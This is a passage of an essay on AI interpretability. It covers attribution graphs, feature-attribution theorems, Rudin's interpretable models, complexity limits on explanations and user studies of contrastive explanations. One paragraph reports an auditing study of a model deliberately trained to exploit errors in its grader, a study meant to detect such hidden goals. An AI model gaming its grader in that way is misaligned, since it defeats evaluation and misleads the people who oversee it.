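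Much of the computation has no label. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. When the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The name circuit has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact while testing it, but the model can't do the task with all the MLP blocks after the first layer disabled.

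A true description of a model's internals may not answer the question we have about them. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it wrote "B" because that letter was attached to the correct answer. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, since that depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

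The graphs also normally show only active features, although sometimes an inactive one matters more. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know that the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found this by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, and they expect such contrasting pairs to be essential to future work. Because they chose a good foil, they knew which inactive features to look for among millions.

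### Is full reverse engineering a sensible goal?

Ameisen and colleagues say circuit research should ultimately aim to explain models through understandable units and connections that hold for every input. They accept that attribution graphs fall short of this, because each graph is valid for only one prompt.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that even near-complete reverse engineering seems "far out of reach", and that the field's practical successes came from very incomplete understanding. The team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach could eventually work, or say everyone should abandon it. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already been moving in this direction. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, suggests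 that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful if other techniques fill the gaps.

The team bases part of its case on its own work with sparse autoencoders, which divide activations into features much as transcoders do. It spent much of 2024 on them and now thinks it should have tested them on practical tasks sooner. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The result is a serious problem for the argument that understanding the internals will carry over to new cases, though it concerns one kind of feature and doesn't refute the findings about names or arithmetic.

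The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that bears on a real safety problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop more complex ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites as an example the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple change to the activations worked better than more complicated methods.

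In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked the team for changing course openly, but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

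*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging work by its results on tasks will lead researchers to neglect understanding. Studying internals takes a lot of resources, and if researchers always compare it with less demanding methods that don't look inside the model, they will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The paper gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that fails by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

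The criticism about understanding is fair, but the tool has had some practical success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. Agents given the tool's descriptions could identify this goal without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the agents could search the model's pretraining text, which included documents about those errors, searching worked well and the descriptions didn't help. This supports the DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first.

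How much of a model we need to understand depends on what we want to show. We can show that a model relies on a bad reason by finding that reason and confirming it by experiment, even if we don't understand most of the network. But a partial description can't show that the model has no bad reasons, because one could be in the part it leaves out.

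## Whether an account can be both complete and readable

A complete account of a model would leave no bad reason hidden, but people might not be able to read it. Gilpin and colleagues think the two aims conflict because the most accurate explanations are hard to interpret, and the easiest ones to interpret often have little predictive power. In two recent papers, researchers try to prove that this conflict is unavoidable for complex models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many important decisions don't need complex models. These positions are more compatible than they look, partly because people use "complete" for several properties.

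### Coverage, accuracy and adding up

An account can fail to prepare people for a model's behaviour by leaving cases out or by being wrong about them. In the arthropod example, "no animal with eight legs gets the label Fly" is always accurate but covers few cases. "Every animal with a stinger gets the label Bee" covers more, but it is wrong about an animal with a stinger and eight legs, which the system labels Unknown. People given only the first statement know that it leaves most cases open, but nothing in the second warns them of its error.

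Todd Kulesza and colleagues use "soundness" to mean how accurate an explanation's contents are, which is close to faithfulness, and reserve "completeness" for how much of the system the explanation covers.

Besides this meaning and the narrower one for circuits, the word has another in feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Integrated gradients* is a widely used method of this kind, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). An analyst chooses a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x. At every point on the way, the method measures how fast the output F changes with each feature. The attribution for feature i is

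Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. These attributions satisfy an axiom called completeness:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

The feature attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that this gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. If the score is 0.9 and the baseline score is 0.1, an attribution of 0.4 is half of the difference.

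However, attributions can add up exactly and still be a poor guide to what the model will do. Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, whether an applicant has a steady job (x₁) and whether they have a deposit (x₂), each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The baseline applicant has neither, and the applicant being assessed has both.

| How the model works | Formula | Attributions (job, deposit) | Score with only a deposit |
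|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants need both | x₁x₂ | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Each counts for half | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½, ½ | ½ |
| Either is enough | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | ½, ½ | 1 |

For the model in the top row, both features equal α at each point on the line, so the score rises with x₁ at a rate of α, which averages ½ as α goes from 0 to 1. The other two models give the same attributions. An applicant who learns that her job and her deposit each contributed half therefore can't tell how losing her job would affect her score, which might stay the same or drop to zero.

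Other axioms narrow the choice of method but don't solve this problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), completeness and a few other conditions single out integrated gradients once one has chosen a class of methods and a straight path. One of those conditions requires two networks to receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. A method that satisfies it can't distinguish between different mechanisms that produce the same outputs, so its attributions don't describe a network's internals.

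#### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lender's problem is general. The result covers every attribution method that is both linear and complete in the additive sense. A linear method treats features separately whenever the model does. If the model adds a function of income to a function of debt, for example, the attribution for income depends only on the income function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, another popular method, which averages a feature's contribution over the possible orders of revealing the features.

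Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score or lower it, and has only the attributions to go on. The specificity of her test is the chance that she concludes "raise" when that is right, and its sensitivity is the chance that she concludes "lower" when *that* is right, each taken for the worst-case model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

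Somebody who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 and has a score of 0.5, and the baseline is an income of £0 with a score of 0.2. A complete method has to give income an attribution of 0.3 whether the score is rising, flat or falling around £30,000, because the attribution depends only on the scores at the two end points. With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same idea by holding the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changing it further away, until the attribution takes any value they choose. This requires a model flexible enough to change its behaviour between the applicant and the baseline, which neural networks generally are.

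A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values (the quantity that SHAP estimates) near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on overall survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might be kinder. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they often aren't. For a family of simple curves, ax² − x with a random value of a, they calculate that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. (The calculation needs a baseline that averages zero, which the printed proposition doesn't require. With a baseline fixed at 0.775, which the proposition allows, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.)

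The experiments are better evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and varied one feature at a time to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing about which direction would raise the output and whether the feature mattered. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For small changes, asking what would happen if a feature changed works better than dividing the score among the features.

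This shows that a list of attributions isn't a complete and readable account, even when the attributions sum correctly. Some other kind of account might still be both.

### Models that need no separate explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should stop explaining opaque models and train models they can read instead. Its main argument is that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation, in this sense, is a simpler model that imitates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is wrong about some inputs, and its users generally don't know which.

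This is a good argument against imitations that are supposed to cover every case, but it doesn't apply to accounts that cover less. "With £10,000 more income, you would have got the loan" can be true of an opaque model because it makes no claim about anybody else. Rudin instead objects that such statements don't help people combine the model's output with facts it doesn't use. For example, a judge who thinks a crime was unusually serious needs to know whether the risk score already reflects that.

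The proposal depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the following replacement in data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
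- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Florida data. The list is both complete and readable, since anyone can use it to work out the prediction for any person. Its few inputs also reduce data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 130 factors for each person and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

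The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The example shows that secrecy didn't improve accuracy, but not that a neural network would do no better than three rules. Rudin also reports, more relevantly, that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

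Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included repair notes and records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, and its most accurate models were simple. So readability can improve accuracy, at least when people have time to act on what they read.

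These cases all involve tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin limits the strongest claims to such data, and says only that in years of work on health, justice, energy and finance, no high-stakes problem had yet required an opaque model. This experience is broad, but it is one researcher's.

#### Why short models are hard to find

If readable models do so well, why doesn't everyone use them? One reason is that it takes more work to find them. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

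share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. It would prefer a list with three rules and 33% error, which scores 0.36, to a list with ten rules and 30% error, which scores 0.40.

There are far too many possible rule lists to check each one, so older methods add rules one at a time and keep whatever seems best at each step. Rudin says these methods might end up with 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. The length of a model therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone searched for a shorter one.

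Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. Gilpin and colleagues describe several attempts, including networks that produce a map of the parts of the input they use. Such maps can leave out almost everything of interest. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map for a flute, so it couldn't explain why the network labelled the picture a husky.

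Gilpin and colleagues are more hopeful about research showing that large networks contain much smaller ones that can learn the same task. The smaller networks may be easier to interpret, but one a tenth the size of ResNet would still have five million parameters.

### Proxy models and the price of brevity

An organisation that keeps its opaque model can still build a proxy for it and measure how good the proxy is. LIME, a method by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, does this near a single input. It makes many altered versions of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The length of the account is the number of features with a nonzero weight, which the user can choose.

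Suppose that a lender's model gives applicants similar to one customer the score

4a + 2b + c + 2ab

where a is +1 for people who pay their bills on time and −1 for people who don't, b does the same for having savings, and c for owning a home. For simplicity, let the program try all eight combinations and weight them equally. Each term then accounts for an amount of variation equal to the square of its coefficient, so the four terms supply 16, 4, 1 and 4 out of a total of 25.

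| Account | Share of the variation in the score |
|---|---|
| 4a | 64% |
| 4a + 2b | 80% |
| 4a + 2b + c | 84% |
| 4a + 2b + c + 2ab | 100% |

Each extra feature explains less additional variation than the one before. A linear proxy can reproduce at most 84% of the variation, because it can't represent the last term, which makes the effect of savings depend on whether the applicant pays on time. In the three-feature proxy, having savings raises every applicant's score by 4. In the real model, savings raise the score by 8 for people who pay on time and by nothing for people who don't, so the proxy is wrong about savings for every applicant even though it reproduces 84% of the variation.

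Gilpin and colleagues favor proxies because people can measure both their complexity and their faithfulness. They propose judging every explanation method along the whole curve from its simplest account to its most complete. One method might give the best one-line summary and another the best ten-page account, and a comparison at one length would miss that. They also think it is unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people can't understand. A system that offered more detail on request would at least let them check the simplified description.

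Gilpin and colleagues discuss an example of a highly complete account, the decision trees that a program called DeepRED builds from neural networks. These trees match the network closely, but they can be very large, and producing them takes a lot of time and memory.

The curve also measures only whether a proxy gives the same outputs as the model, which it can do using different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, and COMPAS doesn't appear to be linear, so a linear proxy could use race to make up for its poor fit. A defendant who relied on such a proxy might get a false reason for their score, even if the proxy predicted the scores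 well.

### Counting the possible explanations

Could a cleverer method always find an account that is both short and complete? A simple count shows that it couldn't.

Suppose a model takes ten yes-or-no answers from an applicant and either approves or refuses the loan. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the model can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ explanations of up to 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, and each can completely describe at most one model. So fewer than one model in 2⁹²³ has a complete explanation that short, whatever language the explanations are in.

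Allowing mistakes doesn't help much. If we choose a model at random, any particular explanation has a chance of less than 2⁻¹⁸⁴ of being right about at least three quarters of the applicants. Even with 2¹⁰¹ explanations to try, the chance that any of them does this well is below 2⁻⁸³. So for almost every model, every 100-bit explanation is wrong about more than a quarter of the applicants, whereas guessing would be wrong about half.

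A contrastive explanation for one applicant can be far shorter than a complete one. Identifying which of her ten yes-or-no answers would have changed the decision, had it been different, takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Such an answer nearly always exists, even for a random model. Changing any one answer then has a 50% chance of changing the decision, so the chance that none of the ten changes would work is 1 in 1,024. But the explanation tells the applicant about only two of the 1,024 possible cases, her own and the one that differs from it in that answer.

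### Testing Rao's limits

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a general theory on counts like this. It measures the length of an account by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the same function. The least possible error for a model f at length k is then

ε(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k

This is the theoretical version of Gilpin and colleagues' curve. It never rises as k increases, and it reaches zero when k equals K(f), because the account can then be the model itself.

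Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly shorter than K(f) must differ from the model on at least one input. This is nearly true by definition, because K(f) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, which could be as few as one in a billion.

Rao's proof establishes that there will be some error, but not that the error will be large enough to matter, unless a single wrong case is too many. This gap affects Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error.

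Another theorem does give a large error. Rao states that for a random function of n yes-or-no inputs, every explanation of up to nearly 2ⁿ bits will almost certainly be wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, and the claim fails soon after that, because standard results on compression imply that about 0.19 × 2ⁿ bits, plus a small overhead, are enough to get three quarters of the outputs right. The corrected result is still strong and easily covers the 100-bit explanations above.

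Unlike random functions, trained models reflect patterns in data, and these patterns make a shorter description possible. Rao also proves an optimistic result for models whose output changes smoothly. For such a model, one can divide the possible inputs into small cells and list one output per cell. With ten steps per feature, this takes 100 cells for two features and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand. If the real data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface within those thousand dimensions, 10¹⁰ cells are enough, which is still too many for a person to read.

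These figures are upper limits on how long an account needs to be, and a particular model may have a much shorter one. For example, a model that gives everyone the same score is perfectly smooth, and one sentence describes it completely.

Rao also argues that local explanations, which cover only inputs near a given one, can be far shorter than global ones. This is certainly true when the output hardly changes nearby, since one number then describes the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof uses a program that finds the right cell and returns its output, but Rao doesn't count the bits needed to store all those outputs. Local accounts are short because they cover little, or because the model is simple in that area.

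### A bound from the complexity of the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They prove that a complex environment, a model that performs well, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They define an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities to any desired precision. This definition combines full coverage with perfect accuracy about outputs.

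For a question x and a right answer y, their inequality is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is the log-perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability Q(y|x) to the right answer. L|e| is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y|x) is the complexity of the environment, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question, and c is a constant. Averaging over questions and answers gives the same relation for a whole task.

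To prove this, suppose we want to send an answer to someone who already has the question. We can send the explanation, which lets them reconstruct the model's probabilities, followed by a code that uses shorter strings for more probable answers. The code takes about −log Q(y|x) bits, and the remaining logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The whole message describes the answer, so it can't be shorter than the answer's shortest description.

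The proof appears sound, but the bound is often weak. An answer can always serve as its own description, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of the answer. Suppose the shortest description of an answer is 10,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 2,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation of how the model responds to that question must then have nearly 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters. The answer itself would have to be longer than that, so someone who can read the answer could presumably read an explanation of that length. When the output is just "approve" or "refuse", C(y|x) is tiny, and the inequality puts no useful lower limit on the explanation's length.

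Randomness doesn't make explanations long. The best model of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, which already accounts for the complexity of a typical result, so the bound doesn't require the explanation to add any information. "Each toss is equally likely to be heads or tails" is a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a bound based on average randomness would imply nothing about explanation length. Their example of a large gap is an environment whose only right output is one long string with no pattern. A model that always produces that string has zero log-perplexity, so the explanation has to contain the equivalent of the whole string.

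A faithful account therefore has to be long when the model has learned many facts that don't follow from one another. For example, a model might have memorised a phone book with a million random ten-digit numbers. Each number takes about 33 bits, so an account of the model's answer to one name can be very short. If we treat the full list of names as a single question, the same inequality implies that a complete account needs about 33 million bits. Language models have certainly learned a great many unrelated facts, which is the best reason to think that no short account could cover everything they do.

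### Reading a long account in parts

Both papers use length as a stand-in for readability. Suzuki and Wang defend this by arguing that an account must be short for people to interpret it, though a short account isn't always interpretable. They calculate that someone reading non-stop at 238 words per minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format, or about four years of reading. Nobody could memorise it either, since the record for reciting digits of pi is only about 233,000 bits.

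They also consider the objection that a long account might be readable if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular account always has a short equivalent, so the theorem already covers it.

The phone book is a better objection, because it has no pattern and people still used it for decades by looking up the entries they wanted. The model with ten yes-or-no inputs can be used the same way. Even if its outputs followed no pattern, its 1,024 cases would fit in a table of about twenty pages, and anyone could find a given applicant's case by answering ten questions. Rudin makes the related point that a logical model can be large overall while each of its explanations stays small.

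How useful an account is for prediction depends on how much of it somebody has to read for each case. The raw parameters of a neural network do badly on this measure, because nobody could follow all the operations behind even one output. A long description made of separate, labelled parts would do much better. Research on circuits is partly an attempt to write such a description, though much of the computation is still unlabelled.

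Looking things up is also less useful for proving that a model has no bad reasons. Showing that the table never treats men and women differently would require comparing all 512 pairs of rows that differ only in sex, which is tedious but possible. With 30 inputs there would be more than 500 million pairs. A computer could compare them, but a person would then be relying on the program's result instead of reading the account. The alternative is a general statement that covers every pair, such as "the rule doesn't use sex", but such statements are possible only if the model has some structure.

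### Imitating a model and replacing it

Rudin's claim and the theorems largely agree. Both imply that a short account can't match a truly complex model everywhere. Rao also proves that a simple model has a complete explanation as short as the model itself, which is the property Rudin wants. Rudin differs in thinking that people often don't need the complex model. No theorem about explanations can settle that, because it depends on the task.

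Suzuki and Wang accept that the conflict they describe wouldn't arise if a short program could do a task well. They suspect that no such program exists for language, since nobody produced good text by computer before large language models. They call this a hypothesis because nobody can calculate the complexity of language as they define it. The hypothesis is reasonable, since Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data and nothing in it suggests that a list of rules could hold a conversation.

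The theorems also apply only to proxies, which have to match the opaque model, mistakes included. A model that replaces the opaque one has to predict outcomes accurately instead. Two models that are each right about 65% of defendants could disagree about as many as 70% of them, if they were never wrong about the same defendant. A court that replaced COMPAS with three rules might lose no accuracy, and it could fully explain every later prediction. The rules still wouldn't explain why COMPAS had rated an earlier defendant as high risk, and for some defendants they would have given the opposite result.

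## What people learn from contrastive and complete accounts

The three-rule replacement for COMPAS is complete as written, but it takes experiments to find out whether people learn more from a complete account than from a contrastive one. Researchers give people different accounts of the same system, then test whether those people can predict its outputs, catch its mistakes or make better decisions without it. The results depend heavily on which ability the researchers test.

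### Predicting an agent's moves

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) ran the most direct comparison of contrastive and complete explanations in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*. Participants saw a map of a 20-by-20 maze with a position marked, and predicted whether a player there would move up, down, left or right, or stay put.

Every participant had a decision tree to help them. In the complete version every branch ended in a move, while in the contrastive version some branches ended in "same as Alice" instead. Alice was another player, and participants had memorised her policy, which was to go up if the vertical position was below 10, go down otherwise, and stay put if the way was blocked. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% of participants could still apply Alice's policy correctly.

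The contrastive tree leaves out whatever Bob's and Alice's policies have in common, but anyone who remembers Alice's policy can still work out all of Bob's moves, so the tree is no less complete. The experiment therefore tests whether contrast makes an account easier to use, not what people lose when a contrastive answer omits something they can't fill in.

Contrast doesn't always make a tree smaller. If Bob's policy differs from Alice's in many scattered places, a list of the differences can be longer than a plain description of what he does. Narayanan and colleagues therefore chose policies so that each kind of tree was sometimes small, with four or five end points (leaves), and sometimes large, with nine or ten. They generated the policies at random instead of training a real agent, and used only trees that matched at least 99% of the moves. Each participant answered one question with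 each kind of tree in each of the four size conditions.

The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 were presumably better than average at reading decision trees. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed, so response time was the main measure. Participants also rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of tree had no effect.

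| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |
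| Large | Large | Complete faster (two p-values, below) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |

People either answered faster with the complete tree or found it easier whenever it was no larger than the contrastive one. The contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but with about 50 people per comparison, only a large difference would have been significant.

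Narayanan and colleagues report two p-values for response time when both trees were large, 0.0074 in the text and 0.000074 in the appendix. The result is significant with either value, but the smaller one fits the reported test statistic (t = −4.33), so the one in the text is probably a typing error.

They suggest that contrast failed to help because people had to keep Alice's policy in mind. Their appendix lists a test of "contrast reference impact", which found no significant effect (p = 0.60). Judging by its name, this test compares branches ending in "same as Alice" with branches ending in a move. If so, working out Alice's move wasn't what slowed people down, though having to remember her policy throughout might have.

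#### Why ten leaves are too few

These results can't show what would help people with a large model, because even in a large tree, people had to answer at most five yes-or-no questions to reach the end of a branch. The small trees took up to three, so contrast could save people only about two questions.

Predicting one move also stays fairly easy as a tree grows, because people only have to follow one branch. Understanding the whole strategy of a large tree is much harder, and a short list of departures from a familiar strategy might help a lot. Narayanan and colleagues asked some early participants to describe Bob's strategy in words, but dropped the question because it was too vague. They think much larger complete trees would probably make contrastive accounts more helpful relative to complete ones.

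Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter contrastive answers can be. BDI agents choose actions based on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that Ann, who has a coffee machine, isn't in her office, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An explanation of why it took its own card rather than a colleague's needs only two of those parts: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

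Winikoff generated 1,000 random structures of goals and actions and compared the full and contrastive explanations for each. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer, so the difference in length kept growing. The simulation can't show whether people understand the shorter explanations better.

Researchers can't draw a readable decision tree for a language model, but they can still test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes one version of this test, in which people read a question and a model's answer, then predict how the model will answer an altered question. The score is the gain in their accuracy when they also read the model's explanation, and it is negative if the explanation misleads them. Researchers would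 learn more about large models by comparing contrastive and complete accounts this way than by using a maze.

### Learning from a likely mistake

A doctor who consults an AI system may care more about becoming a better doctor than about predicting the system's advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether explanations could teach people to make better decisions on their own.

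Participants chose the best of seven exercises for imaginary people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: the intensity suits her, it helps with both goals, and people usually do it indoors in groups. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

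To find a likely foil, Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on the answers of people who had done the task without help, and used it to pick the wrong answer that people were most likely to give. A program then scored the foil and the exercise the AI chose on each aspect and subtracted one set of scores from the other. A language model turned the differences into prose. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer 71% of the time.

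Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The researchers recruited 800 people and kept 628 after removing those who seemed inattentive. The table gives the scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
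| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People who read contrasts with the predicted mistake scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than people who read one-sided explanations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), and 0.65 higher than people with no help (0.37 to 0.94). The improvement over one-sided explanations is worth having, but it was eight percentage points on five questions, or less than half a question.

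It is less clear that the foil has to match what a person was thinking. People whose explanations contrasted the AI's choice with their own didn't learn significantly more than people who read one-sided explanations. This may be partly because participants who agreed with the AI had no contrasting choice, so they got a one-sided explanation. Using the predicted mistake as the foil had an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations over using a random exercise, but this was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was usually a reasonable choice, so the difference might be larger in medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd.

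Contrastive explanations did not stop people from accepting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided or contrasted the AI's suggestion with the predicted mistake. Accuracy on those tasks was 14% across all groups with AI help, compared with 29% for people working alone. The foil in these cases was an even worse exercise than the AI's suggestion, so the comparison made a poor choice look good.

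These participants learned about exercise, and nobody asked them to predict the AI's recommendations. The results therefore don't contradict the maze study, which measured something else. They also come from one task and one session, so the gains may not last.

### Detail that helps and detail that distracts

The maze trees were accurate, but designers often simplify explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how omissions and errors in an explanation affect people's understanding. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people listened to its recommendations and said why they thought it had picked each song.

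To vary the account's soundness, or accuracy, the researchers gave some participants sheets showing a sample of the actual trees, while others saw a single simplified tree or just one feature. To vary completeness, they showed more or fewer of the similar listeners and included or omitted an overview of the whole process. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements and subtracting incorrect ones.

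People whose account was both highly sound and highly complete got three of the top four scores, while most people with the moderate account scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the moderate account to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People with a complete but unsound account had the second-highest average score. Those with a sound but incomplete account had some of the worst scores. They spent much of their time on the detailed sheets for individual songs, and often remained uncertain about why the system had chosen those songs.

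The three lowest trust ratings came from people given unsound accounts, which showed only one feature per song. One of them couldn't understand why that feature was so often loudness. Each group had only four or five people, so the comparisons are suggestive at best. Giving people a complete list of the recommender's inputs also doesn't guarantee that they will absorb it. All 17 participants had one, yet all of them assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice.

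*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

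People who could see the weights of the two-feature model, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were the best at predicting its outputs. This result supports Rudin's case for readable models. But people who could see all eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw no weights.

Seeing the weights didn't help people use the model either. On typical apartments, people would have done better to follow its predictions, but those with the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those with the opaque eight-feature one. Another apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

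Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment with 800 people, a warning that the apartment was unusual improved everyone's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The disadvantage also disappeared when people made their own estimates before seeing the model.

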